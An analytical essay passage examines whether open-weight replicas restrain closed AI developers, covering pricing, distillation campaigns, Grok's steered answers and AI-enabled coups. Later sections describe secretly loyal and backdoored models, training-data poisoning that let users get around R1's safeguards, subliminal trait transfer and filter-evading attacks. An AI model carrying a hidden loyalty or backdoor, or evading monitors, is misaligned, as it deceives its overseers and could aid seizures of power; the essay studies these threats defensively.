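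The administration was considering a milder measure, which would require companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. Officials hoped this would discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It wasn't clear whether the idea had much support. Two Republican House committee chairmen had also opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI, and one of them, John Moolenaar, welcomed the disclosure plan.

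Disclosure alone wouldn't stop anyone from using a replica, but it could make customers less willing to switch to one. A bank angry about a closed developer's prices might stay anyway to avoid a public notice that it uses Chinese AI. The developer could then get away with more before losing customers.

A ban would go much further. It would require American hosts to stop offering Kimi K3 and make it illegal for customers to use their own copies. American open-weight models would still be available, but by Raschka's December figures, a ban would add almost three months to the wait for a legal replica.

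Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. The maker of Cursor, a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. Thomson Reuters uses a version of Qwen that it says it "substantially retrained". Banning such derivatives could force companies to rebuild products, but if they were exempt, companies could easily avoid the ban with a little tuning. An American government website has also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

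Ars Technica reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, both closed developers, lobbied the American government for help against large-scale distillation. They may be right about the security risks, but a check on developers becomes less reliable if they can persuade a government to weaken it.

The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, which also limits supply. AsiaOne credits these controls with helping keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, although Chinese companies are finding ways around them. The controls don't affect models that are already published, but they make future ones harder to train.

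### How much the suppliers depend on distillation

Closed developers may be able to slow the supply themselves, because some replicas draw on their models' outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic described campaigns to collect such outputs from Claude, attributing more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The campaigns concentrated on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot allegedly also tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind Claude's answers.

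Since Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, the companies allegedly bought access from resellers that ran large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' prompts with ordinary customers' requests. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

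Anthropic concludes that the Chinese developers' progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted, but its own figures are not enough to tell whether that is true. If exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens, 16 million would total 80 billion tokens, about half a per cent of what the K2 Team used in the main stage of training its largest model. However, a little good data can make a large difference in post-training, so those tokens could still account for much of the models' ability.

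The differences between companies don't settle the question either. MiniMax allegedly made nearly four times as many exchanges as Moonshot, and almost 90 times as many as DeepSeek, yet Moonshot was the one that later published Kimi K3. A company needs a good base model and a capable team to make much use of a teacher model's answers. Anthropic had an interest in its conclusion, which it used to argue for keeping chip controls. But Epoch AI, which doesn't sell models, also estimates, with low confidence, that distillation saves followers a lot of computing.

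Anthropic responded by building systems to detect suspicious patterns, checking some kinds of account more strictly, and working on ways to make its models' answers less useful for training other models. It also shares technical information about the campaigns with other AI developers and cloud companies. These measures don't seem to have ended the problem, since the alleged total had nearly tripled by October. Some of the increase may be older activity that Anthropic discovered later.

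Distillers will probably always be able to copy some of the abilities of a model sold to millions of people, because stricter checks also drive away honest customers. The replicas' strength therefore depends partly on how much copying closed developers will tolerate for the sake of sales. A developer that cared more about power than revenue could stop selling its best model and cut distillers off from it completely. They could turn to another developer's model, unless the leading developers all stopped selling their best models. Those developers now share information to catch fraud, which would make it easier for them to cut distillers off together.

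Distillers could still learn from open-weight models, though companies that publish weights have begun to discourage this as well. Databricks, a software company that offers Kimi models, forbids its customers to use those models or their outputs to train a competitor. Meta's terms also cover the outputs of Muse Spark Open, and Lambert thinks this leaves it unclear whether people can safely train on them. But someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines can distil it without the developer noticing.

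### Replicas from another country

Chinese open-weight models give their suppliers less control over European users than closed American models do, although CFG warns that a Europe which adopts the Chinese models uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another". A European ministry that uses a closed American model can lose access overnight. If it runs Qwen on its own computers instead, neither Alibaba nor Beijing can turn the model off, raise its price or read its prompts, and the ministry depends on them only for the next model.

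A foreign replica can be especially useful when customers fear their own government. If Washington pressured every American developer to slant answers about an election, Chinese developers would have little reason to do the same. A newspaper could ask both countries' models the same questions and investigate the differences. This works less well on subjects that both governments want to suppress. The newspaper would also have to account for the Chinese model's own blind spots, which tuning may not fully remove.

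The foreign state gains power as customers rely more on future releases. CFG reports that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models across Africa. If many countries depend on Chinese weights and Beijing begins to license new ones, it can favour friendly countries or make others wait. Z.ai, a private Chinese firm, has similar power on a small scale, since American cloud companies would have to satisfy its security review before offering its model.

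A replica made in another country restrains a developer in ordinary commercial disputes and may offer some protection from domestic political pressure. It gives much less protection if that country's government and the developer's own government want the same restrictions. Both governments have shown concern about AI models that can hack, so they could restrict the weights of such models at about the same time without a formal deal.

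CFG proposes that EU governments direct some of the roughly €2 trillion they spend on purchases each year to European developers of open-weight models. This would create a supplier under different laws. But the think tank estimates that Europe has only 5 to 6% of the world's AI computing power, and admits that closed models will remain better for many purposes, so the alternative would take years to build.

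### If every supplier stopped

Existing copies would survive even if every company stopped publishing models. Within about a week of GLM-5.3's release, noze found compressed versions from several independent groups and 94,403 downloads of the full model. The model's Hugging Face record, *GLM-5.3* (2026), later showed about 442,000 downloads. The same person may download a model many times, but there are still far too many copies to find and delete.

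People who had the weights could keep running, tuning and combining them for as long as they had suitable chips. The model would do its old work as well as ever, and probably for less money as hardware and software improved, but it would fall behind closed models as they improved.

Mozilla's estimates give a rough idea of how fast. If open releases stopped with a lag of 4.4 months, and closed models' time horizons went on doubling every 5.5 months, then after *t* months a closed model's time horizon would exceed the best open one's by a factor of:

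2^((4.4 + *t*)/5.5)

| Time since the last open release | Closed model's time horizon as a multiple of the open model's |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 3.7 |
| 1 year | 7.9 |
| 2 years | 36 |

If an open model could do seven-hour tasks on the day supplies stopped, a year later it would be competing with closed models that could do 55-hour tasks. Better software around the old model and larger token budgets would narrow the gap somewhat, but users of closed models could use both too.

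How much protection old weights give users depends on the work. A hospital whose copy of an old model drafts good discharge letters can refuse to pay much more for a closed model than the copy costs to run, however good closed models become. Old weights therefore put a lasting limit on the price of anything they already do well. They offer no protection for work that only newer models can do. For work that old models can do but newer ones do better, users would put up with more abuse as the gap in quality widened.

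Customers could eventually end that decline by paying for a new model. The fully open projects have published working training recipes, and the new model could learn from the outputs of the last open-weight models. But a coalition that began only after the supply of open-weight models stopped would need time to raise money, rent chips and train. If that took a year, the customers' best alternative to a developer's model would keep falling further behind throughout that year.

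## Whether customers' alternatives have changed developers' conduct

If customers can switch to models with released weights, developers of closed models should find it harder to overcharge, tighten their terms, withdraw a popular model or openly slant a model's answers. Pricing is the easiest of these to check because developers publish their prices.

### Falling prices and their causes

According to Mozilla, the price of the cheapest model with roughly GPT-4's ability fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or threefold a year. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much steeper fall of about 1,000-fold in two years, but that figure covers only input prices and depends on which cheap models are considered equal to GPT-4.

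Open-weight models are one possible cause of price cuts, but closed developers also compete with one another, and engineers keep finding cheaper ways to run models. All three causes were at work in the summer of 2026. On 15 July, the day before Moonshot launched Kimi K3, *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* (Chang, 2026) reported that OpenAI was considering a 75% price cut to counter both Claude and cheap Chinese models. Two weeks later, OpenAI cut the price of its smallest GPT-5.6 model, Luna, by 80%. *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company credited more efficient systems. But *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) points to OpenAI's chart of quality against cost per task, on which Luna at its old price would have lost to the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro.

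In August, Anthropic dropped a planned price rise for Claude Sonnet 5. *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) attributes this decision to Chinese competition. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other on 22 September. That looks more like competition between two closed developers than a response to Chinese models.

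The size of the cuts is another clue. The table gives list prices in dollars per million input and output tokens. The July prices come from Woolf and from Taboga's *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), and the September prices come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI和Anthropic开打“价格战”，同日推出“廉价模型”* (2026).

| Model line | Mid-July 2026 | Late September 2026 | Change in output price |
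|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.10 / $0.50 | −92% |
| OpenAI's Sol | $5 / $30 | $2 / $10 | −67% |
| Anthropic's Opus | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 | −20% |
| Anthropic's Fable | $10 / $50 | $10 / $50 | None |

Prices fell most for the small models, which have the most open-weight competitors, and not at all for Anthropic's best model. OpenAI's strongest model, Astra, also cost $10 and $50, so neither company undercut the other at the top, where they mainly compete with each other. This is mild evidence that competition from open models caused the larger price cuts on small models. The pattern also fits *How should AI be priced?*, a paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, which predicts that a closed developer facing a cheap open rival will cut prices for mid-range users, while the users who value AI most stay with premium models.

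But small closed models also have more closed competitors, including Google's and xAI's. And Anthropic said its new Opus, which cost 60% less than Fable, matched it on most tasks, so the top price doesn't show all of the change. Subscribers have also gained from looser usage limits. Cloutier and colleagues describe developers "doling out" resets of these allowances as competition spreads beyond OpenAI and Anthropic.

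### How to separate the causes

A better test would start when an open-weight model first matched a particular closed model. Researchers would compare how the closed model's price changed over the next six months with price changes for closed models of similar age that no open model had matched. If the matched models became 50% cheaper and the others 30% cheaper, the extra 20 percentage points would be an estimate of the open models' effect, because competition between closed developers and cheaper computing should affect both groups.

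The comparison works only if competition between closed developers is equally strong in both groups. The researchers would also have to count improvements sold at an unchanged price, and they would miss price cuts that a developer made because it expected an open model. Chang's report came out before anyone could use Kimi K3.

Nobody seems to have run this test. Demirer and colleagues come closest, using price and usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. In 2025, open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same test scores. Yet closed models' prices hardly moved, changing in 1.8% of the weeks observed, compared with 5.5% for open models. Anthropic launched new versions of Claude Sonnet at the old version's price, so customers got a better model for the same money, but closed developers evidently didn't feel they had to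 match open models' prices.

Du (2026) states in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that each major open release leads closed rivals to cut prices, but doesn't test this directly. Du finds that prices halve every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, with no clear trend for flagships. However, Du sorts models by price, so a flagship that became cheap would drop out of the flagship group. Du also dates the start of faster price falls to May 2024, but OpenAI released the closed model GPT-4o and DeepSeek released the open model V2 that month, so the timing doesn't show which of them mattered.

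DeepSeek's R1 shows how short-lived the pressure can be. In January 2025 it cost $0.55 per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du infers from R1's price that reasoning models are not inherently expensive to run, so o1's price must have reflected market power. But a few months later OpenAI launched a better reasoning model, o3, at $10, still far above R1's January price.

Hosts of the same open model compete less than one might expect. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host that charges 1% more for a model loses about 1.1% of its traffic. At that rate, a host that raised its price by 10% would keep about 90% of its traffic, even though customers could get the same weights elsewhere. Customers may care more about price than this estimate suggests, because some hosts are faster or more reliable and OpenRouter's software sometimes chooses the host for them.

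### What investors expected

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, measured yields on American government bonds, the return investors earn for lending to the government, from 15 trading days before to 15 trading days after each of 47 AI model releases between late 2022 and 2025. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around the 24 closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around the 23 open ones. Taken together, the releases had no clear effect on yields.

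Björkegren doesn't know why. Open models may lead more companies to borrow to build their own systems, or investors may think these models make extreme outcomes, good or bad, more likely. The release dates may also have coincided with other news. The study doesn't measure developers' prices or conduct, and its results for technology companies' shares were too imprecise to show whether investors expected open models to hurt those companies.

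Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, offers more direct evidence. In the days around Kimi K3's launch, shares in Z.ai fell 35% and shares in MiniMax fell 17%. Futures tied to OpenAI's expected share price fell 5%, and those tied to Anthropic's fell less than 2%. Other news also moved markets that week, including fighting between the United States and Iran. But investors seem to have thought a strong new open model was worse for other open-weight developers than for the leading closed ones. If they were right, competition among replicas could drive some of their suppliers out of the market.

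### How many customers have left

Many OpenRouter customers have moved to open models. Taboga estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 and 23% in July. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. On Vercel, which runs a service similar to OpenRouter, open models' share rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026).

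Large companies seem to have switched much less. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), written by an employee of the open-weight developer Reflection, reports that three closed providers account for about 88% of American enterprises' use of AI models through programming interfaces. The figure comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

The two figures differ partly because they describe different customers. OpenRouter attracts app developers and start-ups, and programming made up about half of their usage in 2025. They are unusually likely to change models because they can do it by editing a line of code. OpenRouter's figure leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Menlo's figure covers established American companies, many of which need contracts, security reviews and support when the system fails. It leaves out companies that run open models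 on their own machines.

They also differ in date. Menlo published its estimate in 2025, before most of the shift on OpenRouter. Research by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, reported by MIT Sloan, put closed models' share of OpenRouter's tokens at nearly 80% in 2025, not far below Menlo's figure. Enterprises may also have shifted away from closed models since then.

Counting tokens also exaggerates how important open models are to developers' income. According to Taboga, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens in 2025 and open ones $0.23. At those prices, closed models with 23% of the tokens would account for about 71% of the revenue.

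Mozilla blames a different obstacle, a lack of tools for deploying open models, rather than the models' ability. In its survey of developers, more use open models (79%) than closed ones (71%), and half use both. But open models reach production, where a company relies on them for real work, 12 percentage points less often. A survey of developers is weak evidence of what a bank's purchasing department would accept, but the finding that open models reach production less often goes against Mozilla's interest in promoting them.

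Losing customers didn't shrink the closed developers' business. While the four companies' share on OpenRouter fell from 64% to 23%, their weekly usage there rose nearly fortyfold, from 0.34 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 13.2 trillion in July 2026. Losing customers hurts much less in a market growing that fast. Customers' threat to leave may become more effective when growth slows and a lost customer means lower sales.

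### OpenAI's return to open weights

Eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was asked online whether the company would publish model weights. He replied that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different strategy, though not everyone there agreed and changing it wasn't the top priority. In March 2025 OpenAI announced plans for an open-weight model, and on 5 August it released two, called gpt-oss.

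Customers had an alternative, since they could download R1, Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. These models probably influenced OpenAI, given the timing and Altman's answer. OpenAI would have had less reason to give weights away if developers had lacked other open models to build on.

But two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI launched its best model, GPT-5, and kept it closed. Taboga compares this to software companies that supported free programs while charging for the products around them. OpenAI gave up some control over cheap models, where it was already losing customers, but kept control where customers had fewer choices.

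### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users had grown attached to the older model's warm, flattering style, and some had built daily routines around it or considered it a friend. They protested on social media and threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Within about a day, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users, and he later said OpenAI would give plenty of notice before removing it again.

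On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

These users could choose among many other chatbots, but none was the same as GPT-4o. Outsiders couldn't fork it, and the gpt-oss models, which they could fork, had a very different style. The people who complained most were the ones with the fewest substitutes, the opposite of what Hirschman described among Nigerian shippers. In August, OpenAI may have worried that these users would cancel their subscriptions anyway, or that the bad publicity would hurt the launch. By January, far fewer people were using the model, partly because OpenAI had restricted it to paying customers.

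OpenAI also had a legitimate reason to withdraw GPT-4o. Several families had sued, alleging that the model had encouraged their relatives' suicidal thoughts or delusions. Open weights would have let users who wanted the model keep it, but would also have prevented OpenAI from withdrawing a model that might be harming some of them.

### Chatbots with an open slant

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is probably the clearest case of an owner openly steering a model's answers. In February 2025 users found a line in its instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed it and blamed an employee. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change and started publishing Grok's instructions.

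That July, Grok told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilisation was polarisation fuelled by misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The *New York Times* reported that by the next day Grok was naming low birth rates instead. The same week, Grok praised Hitler in public posts. xAI apologised and changed Grok's instructions again.

Grok's users had plenty of alternatives, both closed and open. xAI corrected the most embarrassing behaviour within days, but it also faced ridicule in the press, and a Turkish court had blocked some of Grok's posts. The threat of losing customers didn't stop Musk from adjusting Grok's politics to his taste. Many people use Grok because it is built into his social network, X, and some probably like its slant. Less than a week after the Hitler posts, the American defence department announced a contract with xAI worth up to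 $200 million.

Open weights allow a more direct remedy. DeepSeek's R1 avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. In February 2025, less than a month after R1's release, the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a fork it had tuned to answer questions about those subjects. Users who wanted uncensored answers got them by switching to the fork, much as Steem's users got their network back by moving to Hive. But the fork did not change DeepSeek's conduct, and the company's own service stayed censored, as Chinese rules require.

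### When staff threaten to rebuild elsewhere

A developer's employees, unlike its customers, know how to build its model, so they can leave and build one elsewhere. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board, which controlled the company through a non-profit, dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Three days later Microsoft said it would hire him to lead a new AI research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees eventually signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the board resigned. The board gave way, and Altman returned less than five days after his dismissal, with most of the directors replaced.

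The threat was unusually credible because Microsoft had the money and the chips, and as OpenAI's largest investor it already had rights to much of the company's technology. The employees could have brought the experience that outsiders usually have to acquire slowly, so compared with most groups trying to rebuild a frontier system, they would have needed little besides time.

But the employees used the threat to protect Altman, the chief executive, from the board, whose job was to oversee him. It would have kept him in his position even if he had been abusing it. Whether protecting him was good depends on whether the board was right, which people still dispute. The employees may have thought the board was wrecking the company. They also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion.

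Employees can also leave because they object to how a developer behaves. Dario Amodei and several colleagues began leaving OpenAI in late 2020, partly over disagreements about safety, and founded Anthropic. This eventually gave customers another supplier, but Anthropic did not release its first Claude model to the public until March 2023. It is hard to say whether the departures made OpenAI more careful or just gave it another competitor to race against.

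The ability to rebuild gives power to whichever leader the staff would follow, and to any company rich enough to hire them. It may restrain a chief executive whom most employees distrust, but it can also protect a popular one from a board, a regulator or the public. The threat that staff will leave and rebuild elsewhere works only while the developer needs them. If AI systems take over most of the research, a chief executive could lose hundreds of employees and still build the next model.

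## Whether replicas protect against hidden manipulation and seizure of power

Customers and employees can threaten to leave only over abuses they know about, and people who are neither can't make that threat at all. The worst abuse would be helping someone take over a country, and a person who controls the army and the courts has little reason to fear losing subscribers.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power. It concerns AI that outperforms top human experts at things like weapons design, political strategy and hacking, which was well beyond the systems of April 2025. It sets out three routes:

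- Singular loyalty: AI systems replace soldiers and officials, and openly obey one leader. Until now even dictators have depended on people who might refuse an order.
- Secret loyalty: AI systems appear to serve the institution that uses them while working for somebody else, as a spy does.
- Exclusive access: a few executives or officials have far more capable AI than everyone else, and use it to plan, hack or arm their way to power.

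The routes can also combine. A chief executive whose AI researchers obeyed only him could order them to build a secret loyalty into every later model, and outsiders with weaker AI might be unable to find it.

Forethought's main advice is to spread control by having developers share their capabilities with several independent parties and having governments buy critical systems from several suppliers. Sharing differs from replication because the parties would use the developer's own model, under supervision, at the same time as the company's executives. A replica usually comes months later, though outsiders can have one without the developer's consent.

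### Capabilities that only a few people have

Forethought expects fewer people to have access to the best AI. Rising costs will force some companies out of the race. The rest may limit their most dangerous models to a few staff, while a chief executive or head of state demands full access. If AI systems then take over the research, hardly anyone inside the company will be able to notice misuse.

Outsiders may have to wait a long time for an equivalent, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview.

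How much such a delay matters depends on what the defenders have to do. To stop hacking, they may need a model nearly as capable as the plotters'. Suppose the plotters' model can find 90 exploitable flaws in a military network, and the defenders' older model can find only 70 of them. After the defenders fix all 70, the plotters still have 20 ways in, and they may need only one.

Defenders have some advantages, since they can read their own source code, take a network offline and spend longer looking for flaws. A larger token budget lets a model do much longer tasks, so an older model with more computing power might find some flaws it would otherwise miss.

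Other kinds of resistance can work with less capable AI. A parliament can ask a year-old model, or its own lawyers, whether an emergency decree is legal. Anyone secretly building a drone army needs factories, materials and electricity, and an ordinary army can close a factory if it finds out in time. In such cases, defenders mostly need information and people willing to act on it. Forethought worries that AI and robots could do the work so fast, and with so few humans involved, that nobody would find out in time.

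Faster AI progress would make replicas less useful, because the same lag in months would mean a larger gap in ability. Replicas would therefore protect people best while progress is fairly slow, which is also when this kind of coup is hardest to carry out.

The defenders also need enough chips to run many copies of a model. A court with a few hundred copies may be able to check a legal argument, but it could hardly keep up with everything a company does with a million copies.

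Forethought proposes giving different people access to different AI capabilities. Help with political strategy would be widely available, employees and auditors would get help with AI research, and those who protect critical systems would get hacking capabilities first. Only a few people would get help with weapons design, and several government bodies would oversee them. This would deal with the lag without giving everyone a dangerous model.

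The weakness of these safeguards is that they require the developer or the government to cooperate. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of them. It still expects the safeguards to help, because some people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, and the safeguards would make such opportunities rarer.

### Secret loyalties and second opinions

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers can already train a simple secret loyalty into an open-weight model that auditors miss if they see only the model's answers. The paper also mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is presumably Grok, which users caught looking up Elon Musk's opinions.

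Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, rank such tampering by how worrying it is. Political bias is the least worrying kind because ordinary tests can detect it fairly easily. Backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it receives a certain phrase or other trigger, are more serious. The most serious kind produces a model that looks for ways to help its secret master in any situation, without a trigger. They think current models can't do this but may be able to in the near future.

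A ministry that switched to an independent replica would escape a secret loyalty in the original system even if it had never noticed it, but then it would have no particular reason to switch. Replicas are therefore more useful here for a second opinion than as a substitute.

The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues for checking AI models against models from other companies. If Anthropic's model is secretly loyal to somebody, OpenAI's probably isn't loyal to the same person, because one plotter would have had to compromise both companies. A government could give Claude, Gemini and GPT the same work and investigate where they disagree. The check fails if one plotter compromises every company, or if one company's model gets so far ahead that no other model can judge its work. According to the essay, the second failure is more likely than not.

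Closed models from rival companies can be used to check one another, so none of this requires open weights. An open-weight model is still useful because its developer can't change it between tests, and it may come from a country whose government has no power over the other developers.

The checking model doesn't always have to be as capable as the one it checks. Suppose a disloyal model plants a deliberate flaw in one program out of every thousand it writes, and an older model spots 30% of such flaws. Ten thousand programs would contain about ten flaws, and the chance of missing all of them is:

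0.7¹⁰ ≈ 2.8%

A fairly weak checker would probably catch a disloyal model that misbehaved regularly, but it would have a 70% chance of missing one that acted only once, on the day of a coup.

Finding a flaw also doesn't reveal who put it there. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese agents poisoning the training data of an American coding model so that it writes subtle security holes for American customers only. The holes are rare enough to look like ordinary mistakes in AI-written software, and in their scenario the company takes nine months to find out.

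Models from different companies may also be less independent than they look, because they learn from much of the same public text. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained R1 on it, and users could then get around the model's safeguards. Another company's model trained on those repositories could have picked up the same weakness. Researchers at Anthropic found that just 250 documents were enough to put a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights.

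### How programmers detect tampering by rebuilding

Programmers have long faced a similar problem with compilers, the programs that translate source code. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how to hide a backdoor that nobody could find by reading the source code:

1. Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, changed a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password known to him. He could then log in as any user. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed the change.
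2. He made a further change, so that whenever the compiler compiled a new version of itself, it put both changes into the new version.
3. He compiled this source code, installed the result as the official compiler, and deleted both changes from the source.

From then on the source code was clean, but every compiler built from it with the official compiler contained the backdoor. Forethought describes much the same thing in AI, where secretly loyal AI researchers would pass their loyalty on to each model they train.

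Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) describes a way to detect Thompson's backdoor. In the simplest case, a tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler. The result is a new compiler that should do the same job as the suspect one, since it has the same source code, though its file will differ because the two compilers translate code in different ways. The tester then uses this new compiler to compile the source code again. The final file will be identical to the suspect compiler, bit for bit, if the suspect compiler is clean, and will differ if it contains Thompson's backdoor.

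Wheeler tried this on four compilers, including GCC and one he had corrupted on purpose. The unrelated compiler can itself contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this test. To evade the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways, and the tester can choose the second one after the attack.

People can check other software by comparing copies, too. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code can produce an identical copy of the finished program. If several groups do this independently and one copy differs, they know which one to investigate. In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* announced that the project, which publishes a widely used version of Linux, would block new packages that nobody could reproduce. According to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from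 Testing*, independent rebuilding had already succeeded for more than 98% of builds for the next release.

### Why this fails for most AI models

Suppose a group of universities suspects that a frontier model is secretly loyal to its developer's chief executive, and wants to find out by training the model again.

A group that wanted to rebuild a model to check it for tampering would need the training data and code, which most developers don't publish. Asking the developer for them wouldn't be enough, because a developer that had tampered with its model could hand over clean data, and the group couldn't easily tell that it wasn't the data used in training.

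Even if the group somehow obtained the real data, repeating the training could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. By contrast, a Debian package usually takes minutes or hours to build on an ordinary computer, so volunteers can check thousands of them.

The result still wouldn't match, because large training runs seldom repeat exactly. One reason is rounding. If a computer keeps only three digits of any number, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Thousands of chips may add up their results in a different order each time. The differences start out tiny, but they grow because every training step builds on the one before.

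Wheeler's method needs a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. Two honest training runs can produce different weights, so the universities would learn nothing from a mismatch.

Comparing the two models' answers instead would not reliably reveal a backdoor. Models that haven't been tampered with also disagree on many questions, and a backdoor doesn't affect a model's answers until someone uses the trigger. If the trigger is a password of ten random letters, there are about 141 trillion possibilities, so testers would practically never find it by chance.

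Even a perfect match would prove only that the weights came from the stated data and code. Wheeler makes the same point about compilers, where his test shows that the source code accurately describes the program, but somebody still has to read the code. Programmers can do that, but one person reading 250 words a minute without breaks would need about 86,000 years to read the 15.1 trillion tokens used in the main stage of training K2-Horizon's largest model. An AI model could read the data much faster, but the universities would then have to trust that model, which is Thompson's problem again.

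Fully open models allow a partial check. An auditor can start from one of the snapshots that the K2 Team published, repeat a short stretch of training and see whether the result comes close to the next snapshot. This takes far less compute than repeating the whole training run, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which stretches auditors would choose. But an approximate match leaves some room for tampering, and the check can't detect documents that were poisoned before training began.

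### Distilled copies as witnesses

Distilling a model is far cheaper than training one from scratch, but a distilled copy is a poor check for hidden manipulation in the original, partly because it may have learned the trait that investigators are looking for.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, instructed a teacher model to love owls and then had it write lists of numbers. They kept only plain lists in the right format and trained a student model on them. Asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. The researchers call this subliminal learning. A student trained on a misbehaving teacher's numbers also picked up bad behaviour, giving harmful or hostile answers to about 10% of neutral questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with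 bad associations, such as 666.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with three open-weight models and added politicians. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him about 78% of the time. One trained on ordinary numbers did so about 0.06% of the time. But the effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, and nobody yet knows why.

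Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student came from the same base model, or from two that behaved almost identically. This suggests the effect is less likely to occur when a Chinese company distills Claude into its own base model. But *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a related attack that also works between different models and gets past filters even when defenders know how the attacker planted the data.

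Other traits don't pass on so easily. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to refuse nearly every request that contained a trigger. Student models trained on the teachers' text refused only about 1% of such requests, hardly more than before training. Students that learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which reveal much more than the text alone, refused up to 85.5%. The researchers used small models and one kind of backdoor, so a larger model with a subtler loyalty might behave differently.

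Distilling a closed model from its text may produce a copy without the original's backdoor, which is partly good news for a customer but a problem for an investigator. If the copy has inherited the backdoor, it will behave like the original and comparing the two won't expose it, while finding no backdoor in the copy doesn't show that the original is clean. A fork is even less useful for checking the original, because it starts with the same weights, including any backdoors.

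### Inspectors inside the company

Inspectors with access to a developer's own systems can examine things that no replica would reveal, such as unreleased models. Forethought says that auditors looking for secret loyalties need to see the model's internal workings and its training data. Ideally they would also see the training code, its full change history, and the code that generated the data. Creating a secret loyalty may require unusual techniques, which could be much easier to spot in these records than in the finished model.

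Anthropic and OpenAI gave some outside evaluators access in autumn 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

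METR's review of an Anthropic risk report that October shows what this kind of scrutiny can add. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low, as the company had said, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. But examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which METR could not have learned by testing a replica.

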